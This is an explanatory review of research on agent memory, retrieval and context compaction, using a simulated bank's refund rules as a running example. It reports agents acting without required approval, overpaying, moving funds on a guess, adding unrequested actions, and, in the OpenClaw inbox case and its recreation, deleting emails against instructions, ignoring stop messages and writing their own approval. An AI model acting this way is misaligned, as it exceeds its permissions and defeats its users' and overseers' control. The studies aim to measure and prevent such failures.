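Many memory systems process a conversation before storing it. A model might extract individual facts, write summaries, link entries in a graph or delete entries that look outdated. The alternative is to store the original messages and search them when a question arrives. This keeps the original content intact but relies more on the search, as *Reproducing LightMem* (2026) explains.

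Plain search has been hard to outperform. He and colleagues compared eleven memory systems with their own two-round retrieval, using three models and three benchmarks about past conversations. The memory system scored higher in only 9 of the 99 comparisons. A memory system's largest lead was 3.9 points, and its largest deficit was 40.4.

The memory systems did answer some questions that plain retrieval missed, for example by combining scattered facts. He and colleagues call this the *memory benefit*, and they call the questions that plain retrieval answered but the memory systems missed the *memory tax*. The systems missed some of these questions because information disappeared during processing. One system, Memory-R2, fully preserved the content of only 73 percent of a sample of 500 messages. (Summaries can lose an agent's rules as well as its facts.) In other cases the information survived,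 but the system had split it up, reworded it or mixed it with other material, which made it harder to find by search.

Searching the original messages alongside the processed memory recovered much of the loss. With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval-s, this raised the SimpleMem system's score from 73.6 to 82.8 percent, just above the 81.4 percent for plain retrieval.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different setup in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* Their baseline, RAW-RAG, cuts the raw history into 256-token windows, finds the 128 closest to the question and uses a ranking model to pick the best 15. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model search results to answer from.) RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of model and benchmark, by margins of 0.13 to 5.53 points. The smallest margin is effectively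 a tie, at less than one question out of 500.

RAW-RAG was also much faster. On a sample of 110 questions, it took 306 seconds to store and search the conversations, while five memory systems took between 1,562 and 9,301 seconds. More processing lowered RAW-RAG's score on the benchmark MemoryAgentBench. Adding either summaries or a graph reduced the score from 48.3 to about 42.5 percent, and replacing the raw text with extracted facts reduced it to 28.7 percent.

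*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) tested six memory systems and found that none beat the strongest search over raw history. Earlier studies may have missed this because they compared memory systems with each other or with a weak search. According to the paper, a memory system's apparent lead can disappear once the competing search improves.

Plain search does poorly with facts that depend on each other. One of Bao and colleagues' benchmarks includes questions where a change to one fact alters a second, much as closing one account might change the fees on another. RAW-RAG and all the memory systems scored below 10 percent on these questions, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 82 percent right when it was given all the relevant passages in order. So the model could often work out the consequences, but the systems didn't provide the right passages.

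These comparisons mostly measure how well a system answers questions about old conversations. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that a working agent must also use what it remembers to choose the correct tool call, such as issuing a refund for the amount agreed earlier. He et al. ran a smaller test on such tasks, using Qwen3.5-4B and memories of earlier tasks. Distilled strategies could beat plain retrieval of old traces on web tasks, but several memory methods did worse on tool-use tasks. The case for plain search is therefore strong for recalling conversations but much less certain for agents that act.

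### When later attempts inherit an early mistake

Memory can also carry information between attempts at the same task. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) had agents try each question five times and counted a success if any attempt was right. After each attempt, another model extracted facts from the trace, such as the names of database tables, and the harness added them to later prompts.

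This saved work. On two database benchmarks, the share of later attempts that skipped the initial listing of tables rose from 4–5 percent to 70–77 percent. Runs became about a fifth shorter, and 26 percent shorter on questions about a large knowledge graph. Accuracy didn't change significantly on any benchmark, but each had only 49 to 89 questions, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

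The extracted facts also made the attempts more alike. One question asked how many games by the publisher Electronic Arts came out in the United States. The facts stored from an earlier attempt included a roundabout procedure that gives 4, but a more direct query gives the correct answer, 5. One or two of the five attempts without these facts happened to find the direct query, but when the agent had them, it followed the procedure and failed. In a 150-question pilot, Li and Tao found six questions where the agent succeeded without shared facts and failed with them. In all six, the facts had made the agent less likely to try another path.

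They doubt that a more selective search of the stored facts would solve this, because the model tends to treat any fact in its prompt as settled, but they didn't test this. For a bank, the danger is that every later session would read a mistaken note, such as "this customer qualifies for a full refund". Tablan and colleagues guard against this by letting the agent write to memory only after the conversation has ended and feedback has arrived.

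Li and Tao also tried *reflection*, where a model writes a diagnosis of a failed attempt for use in the next one. It improved accuracy significantly only when combined with tree search, which explores several possible next steps and uses a scoring model to drop the poor ones. With both, success on one database benchmark rose from 49 to 61 percent, probably because the scoring model filters out bad advice before the agent follows it to the end. But tree search needs an environment that software can return to an earlier state, so it can't be used to issue real refunds.

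Retrieval and memory give the model better information when it chooses an action. For example, a note that the assistant has already refunded 30 of the 50 euros makes a second refund request less likely, if the note is correct and the model acts on it.

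## If an agent retrieves the right rule, does it follow it?

An agent often fails to follow the right rule even after retrieving it. In March 2026, the best model on a set of simulated banking tasks failed about 60 percent of its runs even when its prompt contained exactly the documents it needed.

### From a written rule to an action

Five things have to go right for the bank's assistant to follow the 50-euro limit, which requires it to refund one 30-euro fee and refer the other to staff.

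| What has to happen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent retrieves the rule | A search for "card fees" returns the price list but not the page with the limit |
| The model recognises that the rule applies | The page limits "goodwill credits", and the model doesn't connect this with refunding a fee |
| The model reconciles it with other rules | Another page lets staff refund any fee charged in error, and the model treats this as permission for itself |
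| The model applies it to the facts | The model compares each 30-euro refund with the limit and never adds them up |
| The model makes the right tool call | The model tells the customer that it has referred the second fee, but never calls the referral tool |

Better retrieval directly fixes only the top row.

### A bank's rules in 698 documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced τ-Banking, the set of tasks on which Tablan and colleagues tested memory. The agent works for a fictional bank with 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all, covering products, fees and internal procedures. In each of the 97 tasks, the agent talks with a customer played by another language model. A task requires an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

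The agent starts with 14 tools and can unlock another 51 only by finding their names in the documents. The names end in random digits, as in "close_bank_account_7392", so the model can't guess them. An agent that never finds the procedure for closing an account therefore can't close one.

After the conversation, software compares the bank's database with the state the task's authors specified, and the run passes only if the two match. A failed run isn't always a violation, because an agent can fail by doing too little, too much or the wrong thing. A match also doesn't prove that every step was allowed.

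One task shows why reconciling rules can be hard. A customer asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. One document bars anyone with a closed account from opening a business account. Another says a customer can open a savings account only if they already have an account at least 14 days old, and closing the current account would leave this customer with only a 12-day-old one. The agent has to open both new accounts before closing anything, and explain this to a customer who would rather "clean up" first.

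In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best single-run score, 25.5 percent, when it searched the documents through a command line. It also had the best pass^4 (success in all four runs), 13.4 percent, when it used embedding search.

### What the gold documents isolate

Each task in the benchmark has a set of *gold documents*, the smallest set an agent needs to complete it. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked these sets and worked through each task by hand. In the gold condition, the harness puts these documents straight into the prompt, so the search can't fail and no irrelevant documents distract the model. The model still has to reconcile the rules, apply them and make the right calls. It gets some help recognising which rules apply, because every document in the prompt is needed for the task.

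Claude Opus 4.5 did best in this condition, scoring 39.7 percent on single runs with a pass^4 of 26.8 percent. At the average document length, 18.6 documents come to about 5,000 tokens, so the prompts were not especially long.

GPT-5.2's scores show how much the selection of documents matters:

| What GPT-5.2 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documents | 1.0% |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | 11.9% |
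| A command line for searching the documents | 25.5% |
| Only the gold documents | 32.7% |

When the prompt contained the whole collection instead of just the gold documents, GPT-5.2 passed only about a third as many tasks, even though all the gold documents were still included. It seems to have had trouble picking out the relevant rules, though such a long prompt may also hurt performance in other ways. GPT-5.2 also did worse with its reasoning switched off, passing only 15.7 percent of tasks with the same gold documents.

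Finding more of the right documents also doesn't guarantee a better score. With command-line search, Opus brought an estimated 62 percent of the gold material into its context and GPT-5.2 brought in 46 percent, yet they passed almost the same share of tasks (24.7 and 25.5 percent).

Retrieval was still a large part of the problem. The models averaged 32 percent with gold documents and 17 to 19 percent with search, depending on the method. Gold documents also made success more repeatable. Opus's pass^4 was about two-thirds of its single-run score with gold documents, but little more than a third with command-line search.

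Shi and colleagues had language models explain why runs failed, then grouped the explanations. About 23 percent of failures involved poor searches or unwarranted assumptions, 14.5 percent involved products or policies that depend on each other, and 5 percent involved doing things in the wrong order. In another 4 percent, the agent trusted the customer too much. For example, a tool showed that a disputed payment was still under review, but the customer then said the bank had approved everything, and many agents paid out the credit. These shares are rough, and more than half of the failures fall outside the four groups.

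### Where scores stand now

Newer models do much better. As of 1 December 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.8 Max first on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard with 51.3 percent. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7 percent and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5 percent. These scores are about twice the best search result from March, and higher than the best March result with gold documents.

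Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to version 1.0.1, which has updated tasks and corrects grading errors in runs where the agent recovers from a problem. The search method also affects the score. In March, Opus scored from 17.8 to 24.7 percent across methods. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the tasks offers several methods, with a simple text search as the default.

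In *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, which develops the benchmark, models could choose between keyword search, embedding search and a command line. GPT-5.5 led with 37.4 percent on single runs and a pass^4 of 20.6 percent. It made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2 (9.1 compared with 19.4), but its searches were more targeted. According to Sierra, the strongest agents search again when the customer brings up something new, and they stop once the task is done. Other models take the correct action and then add one nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

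The leaderboard may not include the strongest current models. Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks with another benchmark in its main index, according to its post archived by the newsletter The Code. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra then led the index, but neither is among the top three on the banking tasks, perhaps because the firm didn't run them on a test it was retiring.

### Choosing between an old fact and a new one

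Sometimes an agent retrieves two versions of the same rule. The bank's manual might still contain both an old page with a limit of 100 euros and the current page with a limit of 50. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, June 2026) tested how well a model handles such conflicts after retrieval.

The experiment used a long list of numbered facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones. The prompt includes the rule that higher numbers are newer. Many of the newer entries are false in the real world, so the model also has to set aside what it learned in training. For each question, every method received the same ten facts, picked by a keyword search.

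In the direct method, GPT-4o-mini read the ten facts and answered in one call. In the structured methods, it first listed every fact that matched the question, and its number, without choosing between them. Then either another model call or a line of code applied the rule "newest wins".

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the longest list |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
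| The model extracts candidates, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model extracts candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from extracting the candidates first. Replacing the model with code in the last stage added only 2 points on average and nothing on the longest list.

A likely reason is that the direct method requires the model to find the matching facts, ignore what it remembers from training, compare the numbers and write an answer all at once. The comparison is easy once the model has a short list. In the 205 cases with at least two candidates, the model answered correctly 89.8 percent of the time, and code did so 95.6 percent of the time. The other cases had fewer than two candidates, so the last stage had nothing to choose between.

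Using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini for extraction, with the same code at the end, raised average accuracy from 78.0 to 94.8 percent, a far larger gain than the code itself produced.

These results suggest that an agent can still break its rules when code makes the decision, because the code relies on the list it receives. If the model extracts the refund limit for business customers by mistake, the code will apply the wrong limit every time. Reddy and Challaram looked at about 30 wrong answers, and in roughly half of them the model had confused the subject or misjudged whether a fact answered the question.

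Code still has the advantage that it always makes the same choice from the same list, and a programmer can test the rule separately. Average accuracy doesn't capture either benefit. The gap of almost 6 points on contested cases would also matter a great deal if the rule were a spending limit.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of extraction, because the direct method ran at temperature 0.7 and the others at zero, and the output format differed. The lists also usually held only two competing facts, so picking the newest was about as easy as possible.

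The advantage disappeared on a set of 45 questions about facts that had changed during past chats. The structured method got 26 right and the direct method 29, a difference too small to show which is better. One question asked for the previous value, and another required adding up information from an earlier period. Code that applies the rule "newest wins" exactly will answer questions like these incorrectly.

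### Information that agents read but misuse

Newer and stronger models also misuse information they have already found. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, October 2026) tested four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7) on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Each model tried each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in total. In half of the tasks, the agent also dealt with a simulated manager who supplied information, approved payments and changed instructions. The models fully completed 34 to 55 percent of their attempts on tasks without the manager and 36.5 to 44 percent on tasks with him.

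In one task, the agent had to credit a business customer for two returns and charge two processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it credited an amount that already had the fees taken off, then charged the fees again. In most of these, the customer ended up 344.20 dollars short. The agent had found the fees and worked out the credits, but it didn't check the combined effect of the two actions. The assistant in the refund example makes the same kind of mistake if it compares each 30-euro refund with the limit separately.

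In another task, the agent had to divide a partnership's assets between three people. The assets included 40,000 dollars in cash and an unpaid debt of 275 dollars. The debt already belonged to one of the partners, so it reduced that partner's share of the cash. The agent paid out exactly 40,000 dollars in all 32 attempts, so every attempt would have passed a check on the total. But Gemini in all eight attempts, and Grok in seven, left out the debt and overpaid one partner by 165 dollars. Opus and Sol got it right every time.

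Some agents also paid without the approval they needed. Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which the manager had to approve a particular action and amount. Agents went ahead with the action in 255 attempts, and in 41 of them it did not match an approval:

- In 31 attempts, the agent acted before it had any approval.
- In 5 attempts, it paid more than the approved amount.
- In 5 attempts, it paid 20.47 dollars less than the approved amount.

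In one case, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650, even though it had read that a revised request was still pending. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for approval before sending the same amount.

Grok had no approval failures in 67 attempts, but it also played the manager in all of these conversations, which is a reason for some caution about this result. It also broke other rules about permission. In a task about the sale of a truck, the customer wanted to keep some of the money for wages and use the rest to pay down a loan, but hadn't given an amount. In one attempt, Grok noted that the file didn't state the amount, then put the entire $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account and offered to change this later. The task required Grok to ask first, so even a correct guess would have failed.

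Agents also sometimes made the right decision but didn't complete the required actions. In the tasks without the manager, this happened in 173 of the 574 attempts (30 percent) where the grader accepted the agent's main decision.

Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial work unsupervised. The results cover only these 50 tasks, which Rupawalla's company keeps private, so outsiders can't rerun them. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, did much of the grading. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts separately and agreed on about 97 percent of individual judgements.

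### Do written procedures help?

If a model has trouble turning a rule into an action, an obvious remedy is to spell out the procedure. *Skill files* describe in plain language when an action is appropriate, what has to happen first and which details a tool needs. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on the τ-Banking tasks with five smaller or cheaper models.

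The experiment added three files to the prompt, about 4,600 tokens in total. One covered banking procedures and the order of operations, another covered the structure of a conversation, and the third covered how to search the documents. Each model ran the 97 tasks with and without these files, once with gold documents and once with embedding search.

Averaged over everything, skill files made no difference to task success. The comparison depends on the tasks where only one of the two agents succeeded:

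| Documents | Only the agent with skill files passed | Only the agent without them passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold documents | 36 | 49 |
| Embedding search | 37 | 22 |

When the right documents were already in the prompt, the skill files seemed to add little or even distract the model. When the search was poor, they seemed to fill in some of what was missing. Neither result is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. Retrieval had a much larger effect. Without skill files, every model's success rate fell by more than half when embedding search replaced the gold documents, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 52.7 to 14.7 percent.

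Skill files did help agents make the right tool call, the last step in the chain. The share of database-changing calls with correct arguments rose by 1 to 11 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and retrieval method. Task success didn't rise because a typical task needs about eight such calls, and one wrong call is usually enough to fail it.

Lim and colleagues also counted how often agents changed the database before verifying the customer's identity, which the bank's rules forbid. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 41.7 percent of tasks with gold documents, and skill files reduced the figure to 15.6 percent. But Haiku's success rate fell from 25.0 to 15.6 percent. Skill files did not help models that already followed the rule.

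The measured violation rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Without skill files, Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0 percent of tasks when a weaker model played the customer and in 10.4 percent when a stronger one did. Violation rates from studies with different simulated customers are therefore hard to compare.

The researchers also tried building the identity rule into code that moved the agent through fixed phases, such as verification and then execution. But the code sometimes misidentified the conversation's phase, and the agent could then change the database without verifying anyone. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro and gold documents, violations stayed at about 4 percent of tasks, while task success fell from 46 to 20 percent.

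A later test replaced the phases with a single check on tool calls, which blocked any change to the database until the agent had verified the customer. None of the 467 database-changing calls in that test went through before verification, and the agent completed 49 percent of its tasks, about the same as with no check.

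## Do standing rules survive when an agent's history is summarised?

Standing rules often disappear when a harness summarises an agent's history, unless the harness keeps a copy outside the summary. This seems to have happened in February 2026 to an agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta.

Yue connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was much larger than the one she had tested, so it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and started deleting emails. She told it several times to stop from her phone, without effect, and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same setup had worked in the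 test inbox for weeks.

Yue proposed this explanation herself but wasn't certain of it. She had earlier deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed some. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the later messages telling the agent to stop had no effect. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

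In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with 460 emails and the open model gpt-oss-120b. The simulated user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the history with OpenClaw's summary prompt. The user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

No agent deleted anything before its history was summarised, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 percent). The 100 sessions branched from only 20 summaries, so these percentages are less precise than they would be if each session had its own summary.

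### What happens during compaction

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history and acts when they pass a threshold. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a page of documentation for the AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, gives a default of 90 percent of the context window.
2. The harness asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. The summary replaces the history. Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that its service automatically drops every message before the summary.
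4. The agent continues from the summary. When the context fills up again, the model summarises a history that already begins with a summary.

The harness determines which text stays word for word. Many harnesses keep the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and some keep the latest messages. Anything else survives only if it is in the summary. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens.

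The harness often keeps the full record on disk, but rereading it at every step would be slow and expensive. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most harnesses therefore carry the old summary forward.

In the bank example, the 50-euro limit would probably survive summarisation because it is part of the bank's standing instructions. A manual page with a special rule for business customers might be lost, and so might the record that the assistant has already refunded 30 euros. Without that record, the assistant could exceed the limit even with the limit still in its instructions.

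### Why summaries leave rules out

Anthropic's default prompt asks the model to write down anything that would help it continue, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned. It doesn't mention rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, but needs the rules "only to continue correctly". For example, an agent sorting an inbox has to know which emails it has read, but it can carry on without knowing that it should wait for approval. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the results below.

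A rule's position also affects whether it survives summarisation, and standing rules usually come at the beginning. When Wang and colleagues placed a rule at the start of a long tool-use history, gpt-oss-120b kept it in 36 percent of summaries, compared with 57 percent when the rule was in the middle and 80 percent when it was in the last user message. Halving the length of the history improved retention most for the early rules, which suggests that distance from the request for a summary is part of the problem.

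Explicitly asking for the rules to be kept helps, but most were still lost in these tests. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint from the user. On long chat histories, the share of rules that survived rose from 1 to 25 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 percent with Qwen3-30B. Developers who try this should also check whether custom instructions replace their service's default prompt. They do on Amazon's cloud platform, according to AWS's *Compaction*, so instructions that mention only rules would remove the request for the state of the task.

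Across all the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, only 17 percent of the inserted rules survived. That average is a poor guide to any particular product because it includes several small models and two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7 and 98 percent, depending on the prompt and the type of history.

### From a missing rule to a violation

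*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often a lost rule leads to a forbidden action. In each of nine tasks, the agent receives a rule, does a stretch of harmless work and is then asked to do something that would break the rule. For instance, one rule forbids emails to outside addresses, and the agent is later asked to send a contract to an external lawyer. Software checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so no model has to judge the outcome.

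Chen ran seven models three times on each task under seven conditions, for 1,323 runs in total. Four of the conditions show the main result:

| What the agent had | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule at all | 47% |
| The rule, in the full history | 0% |
| The rule, followed by one compaction | 30% |
| The same, with the rule added back after compaction | 0% |

These are ordinary requests that many models would carry out without a rule against them (47 percent in the top row). Compared with that baseline, a single compaction undid more than half of the rule's effect.

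After compaction, GLM-5.1 broke no rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash broke them in 4 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke them in 59 percent. DeepSeek broke the rules in only 37 percent of runs when it had never seen them. Chen takes this as a sign that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because the summary makes the pending request look normal. But the difference is 16 runs against 10, out of 27 each, and may be due to chance.

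For five of the models, another language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0 percent in the 90 runs where the rule was judged present and 38 percent in the 315 runs where it was judged missing. These figures include tests of deliberate interference, which Chen shows can make a summary more likely to drop a rule.

Rules might disappear more often in tasks where agents are likely to misbehave anyway, so Chen edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the rule was missing from its summary, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary.

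### One model summarises, another acts

One model can write the summary and another can continue the task. Chen tried every pairing of three models in these roles on the five tasks with organisation-specific rules. Each figure is the share of 15 runs with a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
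| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment, but it broke the rules in about half of its runs when it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek or Claude. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from writing better summaries.

Chen goes further and concludes that violations depend on the summarising model, not the acting one. The top row doesn't fully support this. When DeepSeek wrote the summaries, Claude broke the rules in a third of its runs and DeepSeek in nearly all of them, so the acting model still matters once a rule is missing from the summary.

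An operator could choose the summarising model for how well it preserves rules, but the choice can also affect how well the agent does its task. When Salle and colleagues had the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on a research task fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

### Company rules are more fragile than safety norms

Five of Chen's nine rules were specific to an organisation, such as writing emails only in English. The other four were general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's rules and by 6 points for the safety norms.

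Models learn in training to refuse many harmful requests, so they may still refuse when the written rule is gone. But they don't learn this bank's 50-euro limit in training. Violations of the most similar of Chen's rules, a ban on purchases above 100 dollars, rose by 43 points. A safety test that covers only generally harmful requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

How the rule reaches the model matters too. Chen delivered the same organisation-specific rules to three models in four ways and then compacted the history:

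| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, kept word for word | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

This particularly affects agents that use retrieval and memory, because both can supply rules as text that the harness later summarises. An agent may find the right page of the manual, follow it for an hour and then lose it when the history is summarised. Putting the whole manual in the system message isn't an easy fix, since GPT-5.2 did much worse on τ-Banking when its prompt contained all 698 documents.

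Chen's tests used tight word limits for the summaries, which makes losing a rule more likely. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88 to 23 percent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 percent after four rounds.

The effect also appears outside Chen's own harness. With the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available software library, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95 percent of 20 runs and GLM in 70 percent. Some methods delete old messages instead of summarising them. Keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38 percent of runs, while a method that also kept the oldest message had none, presumably because that message contained the rule.

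### Good scores, missing rules

A test of task success may not reveal any of this. Salle and colleagues ran frontier models on long tasks that involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They varied the harness's compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with the earliest compaction, the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on reproducing research papers.

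The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appeared only in the user's first message. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth left out 1.93.

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
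|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Once a summary loses a rule, the next summary cannot recover it, so losses should build up. Some of the rise over time may instead come from GPT-5.3-Codex, which lost the most rules. It probably has more weight in the later averages because, at the lowest threshold, it compacted far more often than the other models.

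The study doesn't show that missing rules led to cheating, because the agents that broke the rules started before the first compaction. An agent that is already cheating may also be less likely to repeat the rules in its summary.

Salle and colleagues think that scores hold up because these tasks are unusually forgiving. The goal stays fixed and the agent's progress is in files, which it can reread after compaction. The rules are in no file. To see what happens when people steer an agent as it works, they examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 constraints from users. Summaries kept 81 percent of these, but the losses were uneven:

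| Kind of instruction | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The 81 percent is far above the 17 percent that Wang and colleagues found. The real sessions used Claude Code and its own models, and the users' constraints concerned the work at hand. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into unrelated conversations, where they were less clearly relevant. But in their set of real coding histories, no method kept more than 29 percent, so the choice of model and prompt probably matters a great deal too.

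### What no summary can keep

Some information loss is unavoidable. Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to a game between Alice and Bob. Alice sees the whole history and writes Bob a message of at most B bits, without knowing what he will be asked. Bob must then answer a question from the message alone.

This is the well-studied problem of *one-way communication*. The paper proves that the smallest summary that can answer a given set of possible questions, with error at most ε, is exactly as long as the shortest message from Alice that lets Bob answer them with the same error. In the proof, Alice writes the summary and Bob reads it, so any method that works for one problem works for the other.

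Suppose an agent's history records which of 1,000 bank accounts have a freeze on refunds, with no pattern to the list. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ summaries shorter than 1,000 bits, so at least two lists must share a summary. For one of those lists, an agent that reads only the summary will be wrong about at least one account, even with a better prompt or model.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses and said they would later ask only whether an address was on the list. After compaction, the model was wrong 51 to 56 percent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 2 percent when the full list stayed in the prompt. A Bloom filter (a standard data structure for such lists) the same size as the summary would have been wrong about a third of the time.

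The theorem applies to bulky material, such as the hundreds of exceptions in a bank's manual, any of which might matter later. An agent that can search the manual again can recover an exception, but only if it realises there is something to look for. None of this explains why a summary would lose the 50-euro limit, which fits in one sentence.

### Putting the rules back

Most rules are short, so the harness can keep a copy of them and add it to the prompt after every summary. Chen calls this *constraint pinning*. It added about 47 tokens per compaction and reduced violations to 0 percent for all seven models. In a larger run with five of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the violation rate was 0 to 1.4 percent, so an agent handling many requests could still fail occasionally. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with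 90 percent when the rule was in the full history.

Existing services can support this. Anthropic lets developers pause the agent after a summary and insert text before it continues.

Pinning rules is easy when the operator has written them in advance, but harder when users add them as they go. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the constraints. Given two possible responses, agents then chose the permitted one 93 to 96 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent without the list.

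That method has several gaps:

- It reads only what users write, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in the manual or in a memory entry.
- It did worst on rules about actions, such as "don't send any emails", and missed 17 percent of these in chat histories.
- The procedure adds constraints but has no described step for removing one that the user has withdrawn.

A related difficulty with pinning arises when a rule changes. If the bank lowers its limit halfway through a conversation, the model can't reliably tell from the text alone whether the message announcing the change really comes from the bank. Chen concludes that such updates need a trusted channel outside the prompt, and leaves the design of that channel as an open problem. Pinning also works only for rules that somebody can state as a sentence.

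Another option is to save the full history to a file that the agent can consult. Salle and colleagues tried this, and it didn't improve task scores. They don't report whether it helped with rules, but an agent that no longer knows a rule exists has little reason to search for it.

A longer context window postpones compaction, but the rule may then be 100,000 tokens before the current question. Wang and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, again giving it two possible responses to choose from. With the rule at the start of a full 100,000-token history, the model chose the permitted response 59 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent when there was no rule. When the rule came after a summary, just before the question, the model chose the permitted response more than 93 percent of the time. Two smaller models did little better with the distant rule than with no rule. The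 models Chen tested always obeyed a rule in the full history, but in one of those tests the long history was only 5,900 tokens. Newer frontier models may cope better with long histories, but neither study tested this.

A model can break a rule it has just read. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. One agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. Pinning may have looked better in Chen's tests because the agent made only one decision after seeing the rule, while the inbox sessions could go on for hundreds of steps.

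For the bank's assistant, the harness would also have to pin the amount already refunded, taking it from the payment records instead of the summary. A gate that holds both the limit and the running total in code doesn't depend on the summary.

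## What happens to compliance when retrieval, memory and review are added to the same model?

Adding a policy search, a long memory or a reviewer usually changes a model's rate of rule-breaking by a few percentage points, and the effect seems to differ between models. The most direct evidence is an experiment in *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), in which four models served the same customers of a simulated bank and only the harness around them changed.

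### The simulated bank

The bank's manual has 40 sections and 11 families of rules, most of which paraphrase EU law. Topics include identity checks, withdrawal from loans, unauthorised payments and transfer screening. The fee-refund rule is the same as in the bank example, except that business customers have a higher limit of 200 euros.

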